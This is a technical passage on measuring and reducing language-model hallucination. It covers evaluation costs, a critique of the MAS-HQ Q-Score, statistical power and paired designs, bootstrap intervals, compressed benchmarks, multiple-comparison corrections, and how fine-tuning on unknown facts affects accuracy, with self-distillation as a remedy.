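Few published figures for compute and spending come from work on hallucination. Those that do include HalluHard's search fees, VeriScore's running time, and the token counts in the MAS-HQ study discussed below. Most other figures come from tests of general ability, where judging each response usually takes much less work.

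*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a shared collection of evaluation results and estimates the cost of reproducing it. The estimate assumes 230,000 evaluations with 1,000 questions each, about 100 tokens read and 20 written per question, and a judge that adds 60% to the tokens. The total is about $221,000 at a mid-range model's prices and $368,000 at a more expensive model's. With a very cheap model and no judge, it falls to about $4,100. These estimates leave out long reasoning, repeated runs, failed attempts and human labelling.

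The 60% overhead figure is far too low for budgeting claim-by-claim checking. In the example above, a model reads a prompt of perhaps 100 tokens and writes 400. Extraction and judgment then process 53,500 tokens, 107 times as many as the prompt and response combined.

The costs that Hugging Face collected are also for evaluation in general. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard tests agents, which are programs in which a model takes many steps to complete a task, such as browsing websites or fixing software. Its 21,730 attempts at tasks, covering nine models and nine tests, cost about $40,000. Hugging Face calculates that running everything eight times to measure reliability would cost about $320,000. Using more seeds and samples multiplies the cost of a training study in the same way.

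Testing checkpoints can also be expensive. The Pythia family has 16 models with 154 released checkpoints each, or 2,464 in total. Hugging Face cites research which found that, for small models, testing checkpoints can cost more than pretraining. A group with few GPUs is likely to train models of this size.

PaperBench shows how much the choice of judge affects cost when there are many decisions to make. Agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, and a judge marks their attempts against 8,316 criteria in total. Grading one paper cost $66 with o3-mini as the judge, or about 16 cents per criterion. With the larger o1, it would have cost about $830. Each criterion requires the judge to examine parts of a research project, so each decision costs much more than the 0.6 cents per claim in the Terra example.

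Falling prices help less than one might expect. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimated the cost of running science, mathematics and software engineering tests between April 2024 and November 2025 by multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest price available at the time. Among the models with the best performance for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell by roughly five to ten times a year. The software engineering estimate was based on so little data that it was also consistent with no fall.

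Over the same period, the cost of running the highest-scoring models rose by a factor of three to 18 a year, depending on the test. Across all models, testing costs stayed flat or increased, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. A group that needs only a judge as good as last year's can expect to pay less, but one that always switches to the strongest new model may pay more and will find its new results hard to compare with its old ones.

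### Subtracting cost from factuality

Some ways of reducing hallucination need more computation for every answer. A system can write four summaries and keep the best, for example. A leaderboard that reports only factuality ignores this expense. Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *The Cost of Knowing*, propose subtracting it from the score. Their protocol, MAS-HQ, sets two agents the same task and gives each a Q-Score:

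Q = (1/N) · Σ (α · Hᵢ − β · Pᵢ).

N is the number of tasks, Hᵢ is the factuality of the answer to task i on a scale from 0 to 1, and Pᵢ is a penalty that combines the tokens, API calls, rounds of revision and running time used. For each resource, the program divides an agent's use by the highest use in the same match. The weights α and β set the relative importance of factuality and resource use, and the main experiments use α = 1 and β = 0.01.

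In those experiments, each agent summarized about 810 news passages and could revise its weakest summaries. Vectara's classifier, HHEM, scored factuality. Agents A and B, both built on GPT-4o-mini, competed with each other. Single agents with no opponent produced one, two or four versions and kept the best. The last column of the table is the penalty, calculated as factuality minus Q-Score.

| | Factuality | Tokens | Time | Q-Score | Penalty |
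|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of one | 0.9144 | 1.62 million | 2.5 hours | 0.5144 | 0.4000 |
| Best of two | 0.9167 | 3.40 million | 5.3 hours | 0.5167 | 0.4000 |
| Best of four | 0.9169 | 6.32 million | 9.9 hours | 0.5169 | 0.4000 |
| Agent A | 0.9103 | 1.36 million | 2.5 hours | 0.5217 | 0.3886 |
| Agent B | 0.9132 | 1.44 million | 2.5 hours | 0.5132 | 0.4000 |

Best of four has the highest factuality, but agent A has a higher Q-Score and uses less than a quarter of the tokens. Li and colleagues present this as evidence that a leaderboard based on factuality can give a higher rank to the system that is worse to deploy.

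The published scores don't support that use of the Q-Score. Best of four used almost four times the resources of best of one, yet its penalty was the same and its Q-Score was higher. It also beat agent B, which used far fewer resources. The differences are also small. Best of four leads agent A by 0.0066 on factuality and trails it by 0.0048 on the Q-Score. Li and colleagues repeated the match between agents A and B 100 times and got nearly the same scores each time, but they did not include best of four in those repeats.

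The effect of the weight is also unclear. At β = 0 the formula subtracts nothing, so each Q-Score should equal the factuality score. But the published results for β = 0 still include penalties of 0.39 and 0.40, and Agent A still wins despite its lower factuality score, although the paper's text says the reversal disappears at this setting.

The published penalties fit a rule that divides an agent's use of each of four resources by the highest use among the competing agents, then takes one-tenth of the sum of these ratios. Agent A used 99.1% as many API calls as agent B, 93.8% as many tokens, 97.4% as many revisions and 98.3% as much time. These ratios add up to 3.886, which gives A's penalty of 0.3886. Agent B used the most of all four resources, so its ratios add up to 4 and its penalty is 0.4. An agent with no opponent is always compared with its own usage, which would explain why the three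 single agents received the same penalty.

Under this rule, agent A's score depends heavily on its opponent. If the program had compared A directly with best of four, A's ratios would have added up to about 0.95. Its Q-Score would have been about 0.815 instead of 0.5217, and its winning margin 0.30 instead of 0.005, with the same summaries and spending. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the Q-Score describes one match and that ranking individual agents would require a tournament. A developer could still make a system look better by choosing a wasteful opponent.

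Another problem with the factuality scores is that HHEM was not a held-out judge. The agents used its scores to help decide which summaries to revise, and HHEM also gave the final scores. Li and colleagues report a correlation of 0.96 between HHEM and experts on 100 summaries, but they ran that check before the main experiments.

### Reporting cost beside accuracy

Best of four may well be poor value, but readers can see this without a Q-Score. At current Luna rates, agent A's tokens would cost about $0.44 and best of four's about $2, assuming the same mix of tokens read and written. Readers can decide whether an extra 0.0066 on HHEM's scale is worth another $1.60 for 810 summaries. A hospital and a news aggregator may decide differently, so a single weight chosen by the tester can't settle the question for both.

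*OenoBench* (Khudov, 2026) reports costs this way for 16 model configurations on 3,266 multiple-choice questions about wine. The questions test knowledge rather than hallucination, but the same presentation would work for either. The most accurate model, o3, answered 83.6% correctly for $11.80. GPT-5 ($21.90) and Gemini 2.5 Pro ($29.47) cost more and scored lower. GPT-5-mini scored 78.4% for $2.82, so it may be the better choice for someone with a small budget who can accept accuracy about five percentage points lower than o3's.

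Prices change, so a study should date its prices and report the tokens, searches, GPU-hours and hours of human work it used. Readers can then calculate the cost at current rates. The study should also report the cost of training separately from the cost of each answer, because a group pays for training once, while a method that doubles the length of every answer costs users more for as long as they use the model.

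## How many questions are enough

Every extra question uses more compute, so a group needs to know how small its test can be. Suppose it trains a model to hallucinate less, and the model goes from answering 30% of all questions wrongly to 25%. Before claiming an improvement, the group has to work out how much the two rates could differ by chance.

### Standard error, confidence interval and power

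Test questions are a sample from the much larger set that the group could have asked. Another sample would contain more or fewer questions that the model gets wrong. The standard error describes how far a rate typically moves from one sample to the next. For a rate p measured on n independent questions,

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 500 questions and a measured hallucination rate of 30%, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/500) = 0.020, or two percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate, here from 26% to 34%. Over many repeats of the test with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

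If the trained model answers a different set of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference is √(0.3 × 0.7/500 + 0.25 × 0.75/500), or 2.8 points. The 95% interval for the five-point fall then runs from −0.5 to 10.5 points, which includes zero, so training may have had no effect.

Power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none. To count as significant at the 5% level, an observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen in 80% of repetitions, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.80 in total. Solving for the number of questions gives

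n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.1875)/0.05² ≈ 1,250 questions per model.

With only 500 questions per model, the power is about 43%, so the group would miss a real five-point improvement more than half the time. Detecting a smaller improvement, such as a fall from 30% to 27.5%, would take about 5,100 questions per model.

### Asking both models the same questions

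The group can save most of this work by giving both models the same questions. Some questions are hard for almost any model, and with separate samples one model may get more of them by chance. With shared questions, only the answers that change count as evidence. Training repairs a question if the model answered it wrongly before but now answers correctly or abstains, and breaks a question if the model answers it wrongly only after training.

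Suppose training repairs 10% of the questions and breaks 5%, so the rate again falls from 30% to 25%. The variance of the change per question is close to the share of questions that changed, here 0.15, so

n = 7.85 × (0.10 + 0.05)/(0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 470 questions.

The two models write 940 responses between them, instead of 2,500 with separate samples. (The exact variance is 0.15 − 0.05², which gives 463 questions.)

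This calculation assumes that training changes the result on only 15% of the questions. Training can change many more results and still produce the same five-point fall, in which case the test needs more questions.

| Repaired | Broken | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 160 |
| 10% | 5% | 470 |
| 15% | 10% | 790 |
| 20% | 15% | 1,100 |
| 22.5% | 17.5% | 1,260 |

In the last row, the two models' errors are unrelated, so giving both models the same questions does not reduce the number needed. A pilot test can give a rough estimate of the share of questions that change. If 15 of 100 pilot questions change, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 23%, and the full test would need between 290 and 730 questions. Planning for 730 is safer.

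*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) made 40 comparisons among five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using four public tests. Asking both models in a comparison the same questions reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15. Even so, 11 of the 40 gaps between models were too small for the tests to detect with 80% power, including all seven gaps of two points or less.

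He also warns about the common shortcut of multiplying a calculator's answer for separate samples by one minus the correlation between the models' scores. With G\*Power or R's pwr package, this gives half the right number of questions. For models scoring 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, the result is 515 instead of 1,028.

Rules of thumb are also risky. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example that needs 969 to detect a difference of three percentage points. But the example contains an arithmetic error. Its stated variances and correlation give a paired variance of 1/12, not 1/9, which reduces the number of questions needed to about 730.

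A small test that finds no significant difference is weak evidence that two models are equal. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) uses as a worked example an experiment in which two methods answered the same 200 questions about videos. One method got 18 questions right that the other missed, and missed 17 that the other got right, so their scores differed by half a percentage point. The test could reliably detect only differences of about 8.3 points or more, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −5 to +6 points.

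In a utility test, which checks whether training harmed other skills, a group should decide beforehand how large a loss it would tolerate, such as two points in mathematics. It should claim that training preserved the skill only if the confidence interval for the change in score excludes a loss that large or larger.

### Claims from the same response

The calculations so far treat every question as independent, but atomic claims from the same response are related. If a model has little information about Elsa Tornvall, it will probably get her birthplace, teachers and publications all wrong. One early mistake can also lead to others, since a model that gives the wrong birth year may then describe a false career that fits it. The twentieth claim about her therefore gives the tester less information than a claim about someone else would.

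The design effect measures how much information this costs. If each response contains m claims, and the correlation between the verdicts on two claims from the same response is ρ, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 20 claims per response and a correlation of 0.2 between claims in the same response, the variance is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times what it would be if the claims were independent. A test with 4,000 claims from 200 responses is therefore about as precise as one with 4,000/4.8, or about 830, independent claims. If 25% of the claims are false, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points, instead of the 0.7 given by the formula for independent claims.

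The group can save on judging by extracting the claims from 300 responses but judging only five from each. The design effect then falls to 1.8, and 1,500 verdicts carry as much information as the 4,000 did. Beyond a few claims per response, the money is usually better spent on new prompts.

Correlation between questions in the same group can make a test's results much less precise. Miller calculated standard errors for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for questions that shared a passage tripled the standard error. Even a weak correlation matters when groups are large. Kotawala analysed MMLU-Pro, which has about 860 questions in each of 14 subjects. For one pair of models, the correlation within subjects was only 0.036, but it raised the number of questions needed from 432 to 13,621.

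In practice, a group doesn't need to estimate the correlation. It can calculate the interval by resampling whole responses, a version of a method called the bootstrap. For 200 prompts that both models have answered:

1. Keep everything about a prompt together, including both models' responses and all the verdicts on their claims.
2. Draw 200 prompts at random, putting each one back after drawing it. Some prompts will appear two or three times and others not at all.
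3. Calculate each model's rate of false claims on this draw, and subtract one from the other. Any correction for the judge's errors has to be recalculated here too.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Sort the differences and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range that remains is the 95% interval.

Resampling individual claims would treat the 4,000 verdicts as independent and make the interval too narrow. Other related items, such as the turns of a three-turn conversation, should also be resampled as a group. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) puts several paraphrases of each question to a model and resamples each question together with all its paraphrases. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library for paired and grouped comparisons like these.

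Such mistakes seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If a standard error is half its proper size, a "95%" interval contains the true value only about 67% of the time.

### Questions, sampled answers and seeds

A result might also change for reasons other than the choice of questions. A model that chooses its tokens at random may give a different answer when asked the same question again, and repeating the training with another seed would produce a different model.

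Asking each question several times reduces the variation in the score that comes from sampling answers. Miller works through an example in which the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Averaging two answers per question cuts the variance of the score by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. Repeated answers can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. New questions reduce both kinds of variation, so adding them is a better use of money than repeating old ones, as long as unused questions remain. In the same example, 1,000 questions answered once give a variance a quarter lower than 500 questions answered twice.

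Setting the model to always choose its most probable token removes the variation between repeated answers to the same question, but Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise, because it changes the behaviour being measured. A model that answers a true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time would always be right, and one that is correct 40% of the time would always be wrong.

Neither more questions nor more answers can reduce the variation between training runs. Testing one trained model on more questions gives a more exact description of that model, but the group usually wants to know whether the *method* works, and for that each training run is a single observation. If every run answers the same questions, the standard error of the average improvement is approximately

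√(s²/k + v/n),

where s is the spread (standard deviation) between seeds, k the number of seeds, v the variance per question and n the number of questions. Adding questions shrinks only v/n.

Suppose the spread between seeds is two points and training changes 15% of the answers, as before. With one seed and 470 questions, the standard error is about 2.7 points. Using ten times as many questions would lower it to 2.1, and so would testing two more seeds on the original 470. With one seed, even an infinite number of questions would leave it at 2.0. A group can learn its real spread between seeds only by repeating its own training.

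Three seeds are a common compromise, but they give a less precise estimate than people tend to think. Suppose the rate of wrong answers falls by 3, 5 and 7 points in three runs. The average drop is 5 points and the standard deviation is 2. With so few runs, the standard deviation is a rough estimate, so the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30 instead of 1.96. The interval is 5 ± 4.30 × 2/√3, or about 0 to 10 points. Five seeds with the same average and standard deviation would narrow it to about 2.5 to 7.5 points.

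Three seeds can show that a method is wildly unstable or support a claim about a large effect, but they are too few to measure the spread accurately. In this example, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 1 to 12.6 points. Three seeds are also likely to miss occasional failures. If one run in ten goes badly wrong, all three will look fine 73% of the time.

Comparing two training methods is harder than comparing one with the starting checkpoint, because the results of both methods vary between runs. With three seeds each and a spread of two points, the difference between the methods has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. If supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning differ by less than that, the group should report that it could not tell which was better.

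### Tests that promise to need fewer questions

*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on ways to reproduce a large test's results with a small part of it. The simplest method is to take a random subset, perhaps with a fixed share from each topic. It needs no earlier results, and the formulas above apply to it directly.

Other methods use records of how earlier models answered each question. Many of them rely on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It assumes that each question has a difficulty and each test-taker an ability. In *tinyBenchmarks* (2024), Polo, Weber and colleagues write the probability that a model answers a question correctly as

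p = 1/(1 + exp(−αθ + β)),

where θ is the model's ability, β rises with the question's difficulty, and α sets how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. (In the full version, θ and α are lists of numbers covering several abilities.) For a question with α = 2 and β = 1, a model with an ability of 0 has a 27% chance of success, one with 0.5 has 50%, and one with 1 has 73%.

Polo and colleagues estimate α and β for every question from the earlier models' records. They sort the questions into 100 clusters with similar values and keep one from each. A new model's ability is estimated from its answers to those 100, and the formula then predicts its results on the rest. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions, the average error was about two percentage points.

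Adaptive selection chooses the questions during the test. After each answer, a program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the question that would add the most information. According to *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), this is usually one that the model has about an even chance of getting right. Ling and colleagues point out that the questions must be asked one after another and that each model gets a different set. Two models then can't be compared on shared questions.

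Hugging Face reports that researchers cut the computation for HELM, a collection of 42 tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping the models in nearly the same order. For tests of agents, the best comparable reduction was only a factor of 2 to 3.5.

### Whether the savings carry over to a training study

A ranking of very different models can stay the same after such cuts because most of the gaps are large. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, tested smaller gaps. They checked how often a reduced test put two models in the same order as the full test, and called it reliable for a given gap if the orders matched at least 80% of the time. With ten questions from MMLU-Pro, no method of choosing the questions was reliable for models less than 3.5 points apart. With about 250 questions or more, random subsets did about as well as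 the more elaborate methods.

They also compared 32 models with 8 billion parameters each, a size that a small group might train. In just over half of the pairs, the two models scored within five points of each other, and no 25-question test could rank them reliably. With 1,000 questions, most methods could distinguish models two points apart.

Putting two models in the right order 80% of the time is also a much weaker standard than 80% power. Guessing would be right half the time, and a reduced test puts one model ahead even when training has changed nothing. In the earlier example, where training repairs 10% of the questions and breaks 5%, about 42 random questions would show the right direction 80% of the time, but detecting the improvement at the 5% level with 80% power takes 470.

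An average error of two points per model is also large compared with a five-point change. If the errors for the starting checkpoint and the trained model were unrelated, the error in their difference would average about 2.8 points. Two versions of one model probably share some of their errors, which would reduce that figure, but the published averages don't show by how much.

Another weakness of methods based on earlier records is that the new model has to resemble the old ones. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports an experiment in which weaker models supplied the records and only the strongest 30% took the reduced test. Random subsets beat every selection method except one, a statistical correction that did about as well as the random subsets.

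Training against hallucination may cause a similar mismatch. It may teach a model to abstain on obscure subjects, and few models in the old records did that. In *tinyBenchmarks*, each retained MMLU question stands for about 140 others on average. If training changes the model's answer to a retained question, the estimate shifts as though all 140 answers had changed, while changes among the others may go unnoticed. Standard item response theory also scores each answer as right or wrong, so it can't distinguish an abstention from a false answer.

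The scores can also mislead. *Position* (2025), a paper on what AI tests measure, notes that two models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates if they miss different questions. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), accuracy on the selected questions was about six points lower on average than on the full test. A group that tested its starting checkpoint on the full set and its trained model on the subset would mistake that gap for harm from training.

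Compressed tests are still useful for tracking a model during training or checking that it has not lost much of its general knowledge. For the main comparison, a random set of questions of the calculated size is safer, with every arm answering the same set.

### Small counts and many arms

The simple confidence interval fails when errors are rare. If a model gives no false answers to 50 questions, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, although the true rate could easily be a few per cent. The Wilson interval avoids this:

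[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)]/(1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For no errors in 50 questions, the 95% Wilson interval is 0% to 7%. For three errors in 50, it is 2% to 16%, while the simpler normal approximation gives −1% to 13%.

The Wilson interval still assumes independent items. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a test set of 156 pairs of legal answers. All the paper's pairs come from 100 questions, so some of the 156 must share a question, and the intervals are probably too narrow.

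When few answers change between two models, an exact test is safer than the normal approximation. It gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. If training corrects ten answers and breaks five, that probability is 30%, so the result is weak evidence of improvement. Even in large tests, the choice of method can decide whether a borderline result counts as significant. Kotawala compared two models on 10,042 questions and found a gap of 0.46 points, which was significant by the normal approximation (p = 0.049) but not by the exact test (p = 0.054). A group should therefore choose its test before seeing the results.

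Testing more arms raises the chance of a false alarm. A group that compares six useless training methods with the starting checkpoint, each at the 5% level, would have a 26% chance of seeing at least one appear to work if the comparisons were independent. The chance is somewhat lower because all six share the same checkpoint. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of the six is tested at the 0.83% level. Keeping 80% power for each comparison then takes about 730 shared questions instead of 470. For Kotawala's 40 comparisons, the correction multiplied the number of questions needed by 2.11.

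Two other corrections are less strict than Bonferroni. Suppose the six comparisons have p-values of 0.004, 0.009, 0.020, 0.030, 0.20 and 0.60. Bonferroni accepts only the first. Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5 and so on, stopping at the first failure. It accepts two. Both methods limit the chance of any false alarm to 5%, so Bonferroni's only advantage is simplicity. The Benjamini–Hochberg method accepts four, because it limits only the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results. It is therefore better suited to searching for promising methods than to supporting a final claim that one works.

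The number of comparisons includes every measure, test set and checkpoint that the group might have reported. Checking the results after each batch of questions and stopping once they become significant also raises the chance of a false alarm. Kotawala estimates that a test that stays valid however often someone checks the results needs about 2.15 times as many questions on MMLU-Pro. The group needs fewer questions if it names one main comparison and one sample size before the test begins and labels everything else as exploratory.

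## What supervised fine-tuning does to hallucination

The example responses in supervised fine-tuning may contain facts the model has not learned. Suppose a training example asks when Elsa Tornvall published her first catalogue of mosses and gives 1905 as the answer. If the model has already learned the date, the example mostly teaches it to reply briefly. If it hasn't, training can make "1905" more probable only by storing a new fact or by making the model more likely to give a year for any botanist. After thousands of examples with unfamiliar facts, the model may assert dates it has not learned. Storing the new facts may also make the model less able to recall old ones.

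### Sorting facts by what the model knows

This was mostly conjecture until Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested it on PaLM 2-M, a Google model. They used short questions built from Wikipedia facts, such as which country a place is in. Before any training, they put each question to the model with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. For each set they took the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, which makes 170 answers per question. They then sorted the facts into four groups:

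- *HighlyKnown*: the most probable answer is always correct.
- *MaybeKnown*: the most probable answer is sometimes correct.
- *WeaklyKnown*: the most probable answer is never correct, but a sampled one sometimes is.
- *Unknown*: no answer is correct.

The experiment varied the share of Unknown facts in training sets of equal size. The model learned Unknown facts more slowly than the others. When training stopped at peak accuracy on separate validation questions, the model had learned few Unknown facts, and they did little harm. With longer training it learned the rest, and its accuracy on test questions fell roughly in proportion to the number of Unknown facts it had learned.

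A model trained only on Unknown facts scored 37.5% when training stopped early and 25.8% once it had learned them all. A model trained only on MaybeKnown facts scored 43.6% and 43.2% at the same two stages. These models always answered, so every correct answer they lost became a false one. Stopping early is therefore an easy precaution, and researchers who train two arms for different lengths of time may mistake the effect of duration for the effect of the data.

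Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model, and only on short answers. Their main experiment also can't show whether training makes a model answer questions it would otherwise decline.

Sorting facts into known and unknown can take far fewer than 170 answers per question. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) ran each question 20 times, with three randomly chosen worked examples in the prompt each time. Asking only once takes even less compute but is unreliable. If the model recalls a fact one time in ten, a single run has a 90% chance of classing it as unknown. With 20 independent runs, the chance of never getting the right answer is 0.9²⁰, or 12%.

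About 16% of the questions in their development set were Unknown. At that rate, finding 8,000 Unknown facts requires sorting about 50,000 questions and generating a million short answers. At ten tokens per answer and 1,000 tokens per second, generating them takes just under three hours. A program can compare the answers with the reference answers, so sorting needs no commercial judge.

### Why new facts damage old ones

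Kaplan and colleagues use "hallucination" more narrowly than usual, to mean a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. They trained three openly available models on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, then tested them on held-out HighlyKnown facts. The table shows results for the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
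|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT, known and unknown facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Ordinary SFT, known facts only | none in the data | 95.8% |
| SFT of the attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | at least 93% | about 91% |

Under ordinary SFT, accuracy on the held-out facts first rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When the training data contained no Unknown facts, accuracy stayed high. This is good evidence that the drop was caused by learning the new facts rather than by fine-tuning itself.

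This may happen because the model runs out of capacity, because it learns to answer regardless of what it knows, or because new facts interfere with old ones that it represents similarly. To distinguish between these explanations, the team invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names built from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. Training on a million new facts about the name-like places lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on the identifiers never lowered it by more than four.

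The team also replaced parts of the invented names with random characters, to make them gradually less like real place names. With 10,000 facts of each kind, the losses were 10.3 points for the full names, 7.2 and 3.8 for the two partly scrambled versions, and 2.1 for the identifiers. Before fine-tuning, the model's internal representations of the full names were the most similar to those of real cities, followed by the two partly scrambled versions and then the identifiers.

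Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory. Learning a new fact changes the score of a possible answer to an old question by roughly

η · A · ρ,

where η is the learning rate, A is how strongly the new fact favours that answer, and ρ is the overlap between the model's representations of the new and old subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes Milan towards Greece. An identifier pushes just as hard, but its overlap with Milan is small. The model predicts which facts suffer most, but not by how much.

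These results make it unlikely that a shortage of capacity alone explains the errors. They are weaker evidence against the explanation that the model picks up a habit of answering whether or not it knows the answer. The model had known the answer to every held-out question, so the test couldn't detect whether it had stopped abstaining. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also examines how new knowledge causes these errors.

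### Self-distillation

Kaplan and colleagues reduce the damage by penalizing the model for moving away from an earlier version of itself:

1. Train the model for one epoch (one pass through the data) on known facts only, so that it learns the format.
2. Save a frozen copy, called the teacher.
3. Continue training the model, now called the student, on known and unknown facts together, with a penalty for assigning different probabilities from the teacher's.

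The quantity to minimize is

L = L_task + λ · L_distill,

where L_task is the usual SFT loss and

L_distill = average over tokens of τ² · KL(softmax(z_T/τ) ‖ softmax(z_S/τ)).

Here z_T and z_S are the raw scores the teacher and student give each possible next token, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. KL again measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The temperature τ sets how much the comparison concentrates on the most probable tokens. The team used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5.

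It may seem odd that the student can still learn facts that its teacher doesn't know. For a one-token answer, setting the gradient of L to zero at these settings gives

p = 1 − 0.5 · (s − t),

where p is the student's probability for the new answer, and s and t are the student's and teacher's probabilities for it after the temperature adjustment. Since s − t cannot exceed 1, p is at least 50%. The new answer can therefore become the student's first choice, but the penalty removes the pressure to make it nearly certain.

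Self-distillation also helped two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Their accuracy on held-out known facts was 85–86% after ordinary SFT and about 95% after self-distillation. The protection from training only the attention layers did not carry over. To get it in the larger models, the team had to restrict training to a single component of those layers.

Accuracy fell more on facts that the model knew less firmly. Ordinary SFT lowered the larger models' accuracy on MaybeKnown facts by 18 to 19 points, and self-distillation prevented about 90% of that loss. Accuracy also fell when the training data left out Unknown facts altogether. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, training on HighlyKnown facts alone reduced accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts from about 16% to 4–5%. Testing only the facts a model knows best will miss both effects.

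In a more realistic test, Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses. They report that ordinary SFT lowered factual accuracy by 7.4 points, but they measure this from the highest accuracy that any run reached. Compared with the model before training, accuracy fell only from 82.0% to 79.5%, while self-distillation raised it to 85.2%. Self-distillation also did slightly better than ordinary SFT in AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares responses (52.3% against 50.5%). But the AlpacaEval scores come from a different checkpoint (the fourth epoch) than the factual scores (the end of training).

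The main tables give one figure per setting, with no spread between seeds, so a 2.5-point loss could be noise, though a 15-point loss is unlikely to be. The main experiments also don't test whether the model abstains when it should, how accurate its long answers are, or whether it can still do mathematics and write code. For a small group, the method's main added requirement is memory, since an 8-billion-parameter teacher needs another 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The teacher must also process every training batch.

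### Three ways to build the training data

The choice of training answers affects both what the model forgets and whether it abstains.

| Training answer | Extra cost | Likely failure | Test that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | None if the answers exist | Stops abstaining and forgets known facts | Abstention on obscure and invented subjects; accuracy on held-out known facts |
| The model's own most factual answer | Several responses per prompt, with every claim judged | Says less, or repeats errors the judge missed | Supported claims per response, checked by a held-out judge |
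| "I don't know" where the model fails | One to 20 short answers per question, repeated for each new model | Declines questions it could answer | Abstention on questions it answered correctly before training |

**Reference answers.** This method trains the model on every question, paired with its correct answer. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use it as a baseline in *KARL*, a paper on reinforcement learning. They trained two models on 19,200 examples from Natural Questions, a set of questions typed into Google, and tested them on that set and three others. The table shows results for three of the four sets, including BioASQ (biomedical questions) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions). Each cell gives the percentages of questions that the model answered correctly, abstained on and answered wrongly. The starting checkpoint was instructed to abstain when uncertain.

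| | Starting checkpoint | SFT | R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 40.0 / 0.0 / 60.0 | 24.8 / 56.8 / 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BioASQ | 55.8 / 0.3 / 43.9 | 53.4 / 0.0 / 46.6 | 27.9 / 65.6 / 6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Challenge | 81.7 / 0.3 / 18.0 | 77.6 / 0.0 / 22.4 | 10.3 / 87.8 / 1.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Natural Questions | 23.0 / 32.5 / 44.5 | 30.1 / 0.0 / 69.9 | 9.3 / 87.4 / 3.3 |
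| Qwen 2.5 7B, BioASQ | 43.2 / 21.8 / 35.0 | 49.4 / 0.0 / 50.6 | 22.7 / 75.2 / 2.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ARC-Challenge | 88.0 / 0.9 / 11.1 | 87.0 / 0.0 / 13.0 | 52.6 / 45.0 / 2.4 |

After SFT on data without abstentions, neither model abstained on any of the four sets, and the share of all questions answered wrongly rose in all eight comparisons. The effect was clearest for Qwen on Natural Questions. It declined 32.5% of the questions before training and none afterward, while correct answers rose by 7 points and wrong answers by 25. Forgetting can't be the main explanation for the increase in wrong answers, because the model also gave more correct ones.

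Removing Unknown facts from the training data should reduce forgetting, but the remaining examples still contain no abstentions. A group that filters its data this way has to check separately whether the model still declines questions.

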